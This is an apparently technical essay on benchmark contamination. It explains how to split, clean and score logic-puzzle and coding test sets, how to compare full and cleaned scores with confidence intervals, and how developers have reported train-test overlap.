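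Splitting the data again makes sense only if researchers train every model in the comparison themselves. Wang and colleagues did this, rerunning d1 and wd1 and reimplementing a third method whose code was not public. A model trained on the old split would be tested on puzzles it had already trained on. If the old training set contained 80% of the puzzles, about 80% of a new random test set would come from it.

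For a model that is already trained, new test puzzles are usually the best choice if the generator is available. The tester computes the canonical form of each new puzzle and rejects the puzzle if that form appears in the training data. If a share c of new puzzles are copies of training puzzles, getting T clean ones takes about T/(1 − c) attempts. For three-person knights-and-knaves, with an overlap of 25%, a clean test of 100 puzzles takes about 133 attempts. When the training data is secret, the tester can't reject copies, but with large puzzles this is unnecessary because two independently generated 6×6 zebra puzzles, for example, will practically never be the same.

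Rejection can change what the test measures if the generator favours some kinds of puzzle. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 kinds account for half of all draws. After 100 training puzzles, nearly every new puzzle of those ten kinds would be a copy, so their share of the test would fall from 50% to less than 1%. If the common kinds are also the easiest, the score will fall even for a model that has memorised nothing. Testing a solver that never saw the training puzzles can reveal this, as in a subset comparison.

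### Holding out templates, scenarios and sizes

Some benchmark builders not only remove copies but also keep a whole template, story type or puzzle size out of the training set and use it for testing. A good score on such a test supports the broader claim that the model can handle a kind of variation it wasn't trained on.

In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) separated training and test items at several levels for a related task, in which a model translates engineering requirements into formulas. One requirement, for example, is that at some moment within half an hour an aircraft must be above a given altitude and flying at a given speed. They removed duplicate formulas and near-duplicate texts, then made an ordinary split of 28,880 items from 33 scenarios and another split that kept some scenarios out of training. Finally, people wrote roughly 200 new items without using the templates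 that had produced the rest.

The small model that Ye and colleagues had trained lost most of its lead over general-purpose models on the handwritten items. It got 51% of the English benchmark items right, 20 points ahead of the best general-purpose model. On the handwritten items, it got 54% and the best general-purpose model got 53%. The trained model's score didn't fall, so that score alone would have suggested that it didn't depend on the templates. But the general-purpose models did much better on the handwritten items than on the benchmark items.

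Part of that lead probably came from learning how the benchmark's reference answers were written. When people judged 100 of the English benchmark answers by meaning, accepting formulas that differed only in form, the trained model and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 53%. This advantage should be smaller for puzzles with a single short answer.

A builder who wants to claim that the test puzzles are new in both wording and logic has to separate them from the training puzzles by both. If the builder only holds out templates, such as three of the 18 phrasings in the knights-and-knaves generator, every two-person test puzzle might still have the same logic as a training puzzle. Splitting only by logic can leave the same phrasings in both sets.

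Holding out whole puzzle sizes for testing prevents copies between a dataset's training and test sets, because a copy, under any of the usual definitions, has the same size as the original. It also tests whether a method extends to larger problems. The *Logic-RL* model, trained on puzzles with three to seven people, solved 67% of those with eight. In *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, a network trained on 4×4 and 6×6 Sudoku could rule out digits in individual cells of a 9×9 grid, but the parts of the network that detect contradictions and choose where to guess did not transfer.

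A low score on a held-out, larger puzzle size is hard to interpret, since larger puzzles are usually harder. Training a second model on the same number of puzzles of the larger size shows what score was achievable. If that model also does badly, difficulty explains the first model's low score at least as well as a failure to generalise does.

### Holding out whole types of 6×6 grid

A builder could keep equivalent 6×6 Sudoku solutions from appearing in both the training and test sets by training on forty of the roughly fifty types of grid and testing on the rest, although *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* says such a split is impossible.

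Sorting the puzzles by type takes little computation. For each solution, a program goes through the 3,456 permitted rearrangements, renumbers the digits in each by order of first appearance, and keeps the version that comes first in sorted order. For the 1,200 puzzles in the 2026 Sudoku audit, that is about four million grids. Every puzzle whose solution is of a held-out type then goes to the test set, so relabelling or rearranging the training puzzles can't produce a grid of that type.

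The small number of types limits what we can conclude from such a test. If a model's accuracy varies across types with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over ten types has a standard error of about six points, even if the test contains thousands of puzzles. The held-out types may also happen to be easier than the rest; in 4×4 Sudoku, for example, the smaller type is easier. Training five models, each with a different ten types held out, would test every type once and reduce both problems, but it would take five times the compute.

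For random 6×6 puzzles with about twenty clues, an ordinary split is enough to show that a model can solve new puzzles, because two such puzzles are almost never equivalent. Holding out types is necessary only to show that the model isn't completing familiar grids.

### When a puzzle is too small to be a test

Sometimes no split will work, because a test can have many puzzles but very few kinds of puzzle. If a model solves or fails all the puzzles of a kind together, the effective sample size is the number of kinds. The table assumes that a builder holds out a fifth of the kinds and that the model solves half of those.

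| Puzzle and definition of a kind | Kinds | Held out | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku, by solution after relabelling | 12 | 2 | 35 points |
| 6×6 Sudoku, by type of solution | about 50 | 10 | 16 points |
| Two-person knights-and-knaves, by meaning | 57 | 11 | 15 points |
| Three-person knights-and-knaves, by meaning | about 3,500 | 700 | 2 points |

These are worst cases, because models rarely treat all puzzles of a kind alike. A reasonable minimum is about 100 held-out kinds, which keeps the worst-case error to five points. If a fifth of the kinds go to the test set, the puzzle type needs at least 500 kinds in total.

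A builder should count kinds of puzzle under the loosest definition that a model could plausibly exploit. For example, a model that has learned to relabel digits needs only 12 stored grids to answer every 4×4 Sudoku puzzle, even though 565,820 puzzles remain distinct after relabelling.

Very small puzzles can still be useful for finding faults. If a model fails on 4×4 grids after training on thousands of them, something is probably wrong with the training or the code. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* uses its 4×4 results only to check that the program works, and bases its claims about new kinds of grid on 9×9 puzzles.

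## Reporting full and cleaned scores side by side

Deleting copies of training puzzles from a test set gives two scores, one on the full set and one on the cleaned set. Earlier papers usually report only the full score, so new results need it for comparison. The cleaned score is closer to what most readers want to know. The difference between the scores may come from recall or from the removed puzzles being easier, and the two scores alone can't show which.

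### What to publish

Readers can judge the two scores only if the report also gives:

- the definition of a copy, precise enough for someone else to apply
- the training data that the tester searched, stage by stage, and any data left unsearched
- the number of puzzles and the accuracy for the full, cleaned and removed puzzles
- the same figures for each puzzle size or difficulty level, with intervals
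- a list of the removed puzzles and, ideally, each model's result on every puzzle

*Concise-9B* (2026), which describes a small reasoning model, is a good example of the first three items on the data side. It states its matching rules and lists how many problems each mathematics competition had left after the search, from 19 for AIME 2025 to 53 for another contest. It then checks every test problem against the problems actually used in training, this time for shared runs of eight words, and excludes another 465. If the developers had said only that they "decontaminated" the tests, readers could not have known how much the choice of rule mattered. The counts also show that some scores are imprecise, since one problem out of 19 is worth more than five points.

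The list of removed puzzles should identify each one by its ID number or a hash of its canonical form, because reposting the puzzles with their answers would give future models another copy to train on.

Suppose a tester runs a model on 700 zebra puzzles and finds copies of 140 of them in the model's training data.

| Puzzles | Number | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 700 | 490 | 70% | 67% to 73% |
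| Cleaned test set | 560 | 364 | 65% | 61% to 69% |
| Removed puzzles | 140 | 126 | 90% | 85% to 95% |

The report should also estimate how many copies the search missed, for example by planting known copies and counting how many it finds. If the search finds 90% of copies, about 16 remain in the cleaned set. If the model solves 90% of those too, its score on the uncopied puzzles is about 64%, close to the reported 65%. If the search finds only half of the copies, that score falls to 57%.

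### How precise the gap is

For a score p on n puzzles, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The same 560 puzzles are in both the full and cleaned sets, so luck on those puzzles moves both scores together. The overlap between the scores' intervals therefore doesn't show that the five-point gap could be chance. Treating the scores as independent would give an interval for the gap of −0.2 to 10.2 points, which is far too wide.

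The removed and cleaned puzzles have no members in common, so they are the right groups to compare:

(0.90 − 0.65) ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/140 + 0.65 × 0.35/560) = 0.25 ± 0.063

The model scored 25 points higher on the removed puzzles than on the rest, with an interval of about 19 to 31. Since the removed puzzles make up a fifth of the full set, the gap between the full and cleaned scores is a fifth of that difference, or five points, with an interval of about 3.7 to 6.3.

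This formula is unreliable when a model solves nearly all or nearly none of the puzzles. At 100% it gives an interval of zero width, however few puzzles there were. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* uses it for its Sudoku results and reports an interval of 97.9% to 100% for a perfect score on 180 puzzles. When a model solves all n puzzles, the lower limit is n/(n + 3.84), which is only 72% for ten out of ten. Small groups of removed puzzles often produce scores like this.

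Both formulas also assume that results on different puzzles are independent. If five questions share one story, a model tends to get them right or wrong together. The tester can then use a bootstrap, drawing whole stories at random with replacement, recalculating the gap, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these gaps is the 95% interval.

### Why the gap is not yet inflation

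The 25 points show that the model did better on the removed puzzles, but not why. Small puzzles are the most likely to recur by chance, and they are usually easy. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's data.

Scores on flagged and unflagged tasks can differ widely even when the model never trained on the test. *P(Yes)* (Stambler, 2026) flagged every task that earlier experiments in the same project had used. The same selection rule produced two sets of 68 short forms, one flagged and one unflagged. Qwen3.8-27B, which the project never trained, completed 73.5% of the flagged forms correctly and 45.6% of the unflagged ones. The most likely reason is that the sets contain different kinds of work, since 41 of the flagged forms are spreadsheet tasks and none of the unflagged ones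 are.

The tester can make two corrections, both of which need more detail than the first table gives. Suppose the 700 invented puzzles come in two sizes, and the tester also runs a second model that never saw the training set.

| Model and puzzle size | Removed puzzles | Cleaned puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 3×3 | 96 of 100 (96%) | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| Trained model, 5×5 | 30 of 40 (75%) | 180 of 360 (50%) |
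| Untrained model, 3×3 | 68 of 100 (68%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |
| Untrained model, 5×5 | 16 of 40 (40%) | 144 of 360 (40%) |

The first correction reweights the cleaned results to the full set's mix of sizes. If the full set has N puzzles, N_k of them of size k, the reweighted score is

Σ (N_k/N) × (cleaned accuracy at size k)

The full set has 300 small puzzles and 400 large ones, so the reweighted score is (300/700) × 92% + (400/700) × 50% = 68%. Cleaning removed a third of the small puzzles but only a tenth of the large ones, which accounts for three of the five points between the full score of 70% and the cleaned score of 65%. The remaining difference is two points, with an interval of about 0.9 to 3.1. In the ZebraLogic leak, the copies were mostly of larger puzzles, so reweighting would lower the cleaned score instead.

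The second correction uses the untrained model to measure difficulty. Across both sizes, it solves 60% of the removed puzzles and 50% of the cleaned ones. Since it can't have recalled any from the training set, this ten-point gap must come from difficulty or chance. Subtracting those ten points from the trained model's 25-point gap leaves 15, which corresponds to three points on the full score. The interval is wide, about 0.8 to 5.2 points if the two models' errors are unrelated, because it includes the uncertainty in four accuracies.

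Subtraction gives an estimate of three points, while comparing the models within each size gives two. They differ because subtraction assumes that an easier mix of puzzles helps both models equally. In this example it helps the trained model more, since that model scores 42 points higher on small puzzles than on large ones, while the untrained model scores only 28 points higher. Comparing within each size is safer. Here the untrained model scores the same on the removed and remaining puzzles of each size, so the two-point estimate needs no further correction. If it had scored higher on the removed 5×5 puzzles than on the remaining ones, the removed puzzles would have to be easier in some way that size doesn't capture, and the tester should subtract that gap too.

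The best untrained model is the same model before it trained on the data in question, because another company's model may have trained on copies of the puzzles from elsewhere. The untrained model must solve some of the puzzles and fail others, since a model that solves none will show no gap between the full and cleaned scores, however much the puzzles differ.

Even a corrected gap leaves out any gain that spread to uncopied puzzles, as in the MuSR experiments.

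Builders who plan the comparison in advance can avoid some of this work. *What must be built in?* uses two 4×4 Sudoku test sets of the same size, one on held-out grids and one on familiar grids. The main set has 300 puzzles at each depth (the number of rounds of deduction a puzzle needs), so the scores don't need reweighting by depth. The study also drew the split and recorded its hash before the main training runs, so nobody could adjust it after seeing the scores.

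### What 26 removed puzzles can show

*A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* reports both scores for LogicPuzzles, where 26 training puzzles recur in the test set. The main text gives scores for the 74 test puzzles left after cleaning, and an appendix gives scores for all 100 so that readers can compare them with earlier work.

The models in this study translate each puzzle into a logic program, which a solver then runs. The study tested them with a simple prompt containing two examples and with a six-step series of prompts designed for this dataset. The results for Llama 3.3 70B are below. The last column is the difference between the other two.

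| Prompt and stage | Full (100) | Cleaned (74) | Removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, before training | 27% | 31% | 15% |
| Simple prompt, after training | 60% | 55% | 73% |
| Six-step prompts, before training | 61% | 57% | 73% |
| Six-step prompts, after training | 80% | 78% | 85% |

Training helps on both sets, and the paper describes the tendencies on them as "very similar". But with the simple prompt, training raised the full score by 33 points and the cleaned score by only 24.

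Llama before training is the ideal untrained model for the second correction, which gives opposite results depending on the prompt. With the simple prompt, Llama scored 16 points lower on the removed puzzles than on the others before training and 18 points higher afterwards. That net change of 33 points looks like strong evidence of recall. With the six-step prompts, its lead on the removed puzzles fell from 16 points before training to six afterwards, a net change of −10.

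The small number of puzzles explains much of the conflict. Treating all four accuracies in each comparison as independent gives an interval of about 6 to 60 points for the first net change and about −37 to 16 for the second. The true intervals are probably somewhat narrower because the same puzzles were tested before and after training, but calculating them would require the result for each puzzle. The prompts may also matter, since a model that has memorised how to encode a puzzle in one step can't necessarily use that encoding in a six-step procedure. On this evidence, the copies probably helped with the simple prompt, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

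With the simple prompt, the two smallest models in the study scored zero on both the full and cleaned sets before training, so their scores don't show which puzzles were easier. The comparison works only if the untrained model solves some of the puzzles.

### When a size has no clean puzzles left

If every puzzle of one size has a copy, there is no cleaned score for that size. This happens at 4×4 and 6×6 in the 2026 Sudoku audit if equivalent solutions count as copies. A loose definition of a copy can also exclude every item in a benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's data for every MBPP programming task, so under their definition MBPP has no cleaned score for that model.

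If cleaning removes every puzzle of a given size, the report should mark the cleaned accuracy for that size as unavailable. Suppose we added 100 puzzles of size 2×2 to the 700 invented puzzles, all of them copied, and the model solved them all. The full score would rise to 74%, while the cleaned score would still be 65%. Much of that nine-point gap would come from comparing a set that includes 2×2 puzzles with one that doesn't. A fair comparison leaves the 2×2 puzzles out of both scores, which gives 70% and 65% as before, or 70% and 68% after reweighting.

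If readers need a figure for all 800 puzzles, it should be a range. The model might solve none or all of a set of uncopied 2×2 puzzles, so its reweighted score lies between 59.5% and 72%. Using the 3×3 accuracy for the 2×2 puzzles would give a single number, but only by assuming that the model is equally accurate on both sizes.

Generating fresh puzzles of the missing size is better if that size allows enough different ones. 4×4 Sudoku and two-person knights-and-knaves allow too few, so the tester should report the results for those sizes separately. A size with only four or five clean puzzles has nearly the same problem, since each puzzle changes the accuracy by 20 points or more. The tester can merge such a size with a neighbouring one and disclose the merge in the report.

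### How developers have reported overlap

Reporting a second score is an older practice than most of the benchmarks discussed here. In 2020, OpenAI compared GPT-3's scores on full benchmarks with its scores on "clean" subsets, which left out items that shared a long run of words with the training data. For GPT-4 in 2023, the company removed the exam questions that its 50-character search had found and published the lower of the full and cleaned scores. This is cautious but biases the results slightly downward, because removing questions at random can also raise or lower a score a little, and OpenAI always took the lower figure.

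Few developers report how much their training data overlaps with test sets. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined the reports for 30 models and found that the public could determine the overlap for nine. For four of these, developers had released the training data under open licences, and for the other five they had published their method and overlap statistics. Zhang and colleagues obtained information about three more models by contacting the developers. They argue that developers should publish overlap statistics, training data or both whenever they report results on a public test set.

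An overlap statistic is much better than nothing, since readers can use it to work out the most that copied puzzles could have raised the score. But it doesn't show how the model did on those puzzles, and outsiders can't calculate that without a list of them.

Some recent model announcements mention possible memorization only in footnotes. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, quotes two of them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it wrote beside one programming score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic wrote in its release of Claude Opus 4.7 that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in three programming benchmarks. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset.

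One of the fullest recent comparisons comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which a model receives up to 16 experimental results and outputs the probability that a biological claim is true. They assigned items to training and test at random, so the result that settles a test claim could also appear as evidence in a training item. They counted how often this happened in each 2,000-item part of the test.

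| Part of the dataset | Possible results that appear in training | Test items with overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Drug effects on cancer cells | 0.39% | 11 (0.6%) |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 15.1% | 202 (10.1%) |
| Genetic variants and traits | 92.5% of those in the dataset | 1,065 (53.2%) |

They scored seven models with and without the overlapping items. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true and 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Removing the overlap changed the average Brier score over the three parts by at most 0.005 for the three models trained on the dataset, and the ranking of all seven models stayed the same.

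The untrained models in the comparison also did better on the overlapping items, and on the genetic-variant part their scores changed more than those of two of the trained models. Most of the effect therefore came from the overlapping items being easier. On the cancer-gene part, however, the trained models did better on the overlapping items and the untrained ones did worse. This suggests recall, though it added only about 0.004 to that part's full score.

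The unchanged ranking is weak evidence that the overlap has little effect. The best trained model scored 0.177 and the leading general-purpose models scored no higher than about 0.25, so a shift of 0.005 could not have reversed their order. The average over the three parts also includes one with almost no overlap, which dilutes any effect in the other two. Igoe and colleagues avoid misleading readers by reporting each part separately, and they plan to remove the overlap in a later version.

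### Which score to put first

The full score is worth reporting because it covers the same puzzles as earlier papers. This continuity is also the main argument for leading with the full score, but it is a poor one. If a new model trained on copies of the test puzzles and the older models did not, the full scores favour the new model.

The cleaned score is the better headline when the cleaned set is large and the tester was able to search the training data. The headline score should be reweighted to match the full set's mix of puzzle sizes, with the unweighted cleaned score beside it. In the invented example, the report would lead with 68% and also give 65% and 70%. When the overlap is 1% or less, the choice of headline hardly matters.

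A third choice is to retire the benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. OpenAI introduced the set in August 2024, and developers came to report scores on it routinely. In February 2026, the company announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting these scores, and recommended that others do the same.

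OpenAI gave two reasons. First, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark), mostly tests that reject correct solutions. Second, the company used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks, and each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some of them.

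The two problems made each other worse. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as the name of a new parameter, and a model that had seen the original fix could supply them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning referred to the release notes where the parameter appeared.

A cleaned score would have been hard to produce here. Reciting a fix is good evidence that a model has seen the task, but the task may have been in the training data even if questioning doesn't draw out the fix. OpenAI could therefore identify some contaminated tasks but couldn't certify the rest as clean. Removing copies also doesn't correct faulty tests.

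The strongest argument against retiring a benchmark too readily is what happened to SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra dates the withdrawal to July 2026, five months after the first announcement, and objects that OpenAI published its findings both times without the labels for each task. Outsiders therefore can't compute a score on the sound tasks of either benchmark.

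Logic puzzles are much easier to replace, because a generator and its solver can supply a new, reliably marked test with the same puzzle sizes in minutes. It makes sense to retire a test when too few clean puzzles are left, or when the training data is secret and the test has been public for years. An overlap of 5% in a test of 1,000 puzzles is no reason to retire it, because the 950 clean puzzles give almost the same precision. At 95% overlap, only 50 clean puzzles are left, and the confidence interval for a score near 50% is 14 points either way.

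### Ranking several models

A test puzzle can have copies in one model's training data but not in another's, so a table of cleaned scores may compare models on different sets of puzzles. In another invented example, a test has 100 small puzzles and 100 large ones. Without training on copies, two equally good models would each solve 90% of the small puzzles and 50% of the large ones. Model A trained on copies of 60 of the large puzzles, and model B trained on copies of 60 of the small ones.

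| | Small puzzles | Large puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's own cleaned set | 100 | 40 | 79% |
| Model B's own cleaned set | 40 | 100 | 61% |
| Puzzles clean for both | 40 | 40 | 70% for each |

Model A leads by 17 points when each model is ranked by its own cleaned score. This lead comes entirely from which puzzles the tester removed. To rank the models together, the tester therefore needs to score them all on the puzzles that are clean for every model in the table. Reweighting each model's own cleaned results to the same mix of puzzle sizes would also fix this example, but only because difficulty in it depends on size alone.

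The shared subset shrinks with every model added, though probably slowly when the test puzzles in the models' training data come from the same public sources. But adding one heavily contaminated model can remove most of the puzzles from the subset, so it is sometimes better to leave that model out of the ranking and report it separately.

Running all the models on the same puzzles recovers some of the lost precision. Suppose model A solves 210 of 300 shared puzzles and model B solves 190. If 45 puzzles were solved only by A and 25 only by B, A's lead is 6.7 percentage points, with an interval of about 1.3 to 12.1. Treating the scores as if they came from different puzzles would widen the interval to about −0.8 to 14.2, and the lead could then look like chance. Calculating the narrower interval requires each model's result on every puzzle, so the published files should include those results.

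Even so, very small subsets give imprecise results. Stambler compared a model with and without an added search procedure on the same 47 logic puzzles, and the 48-point gain had an interval of 33 to 62 points. Differences between leading models are usually much smaller than that.

Nobody outside the company knows which puzzles a closed model was trained on, so no subset is known to be clean for it. In a ranking based on a set cleaned for the open models, the closed model would still have an advantage on any puzzle it had seen. A fresh set of large generated puzzles allows a fair comparison between the two kinds of model.
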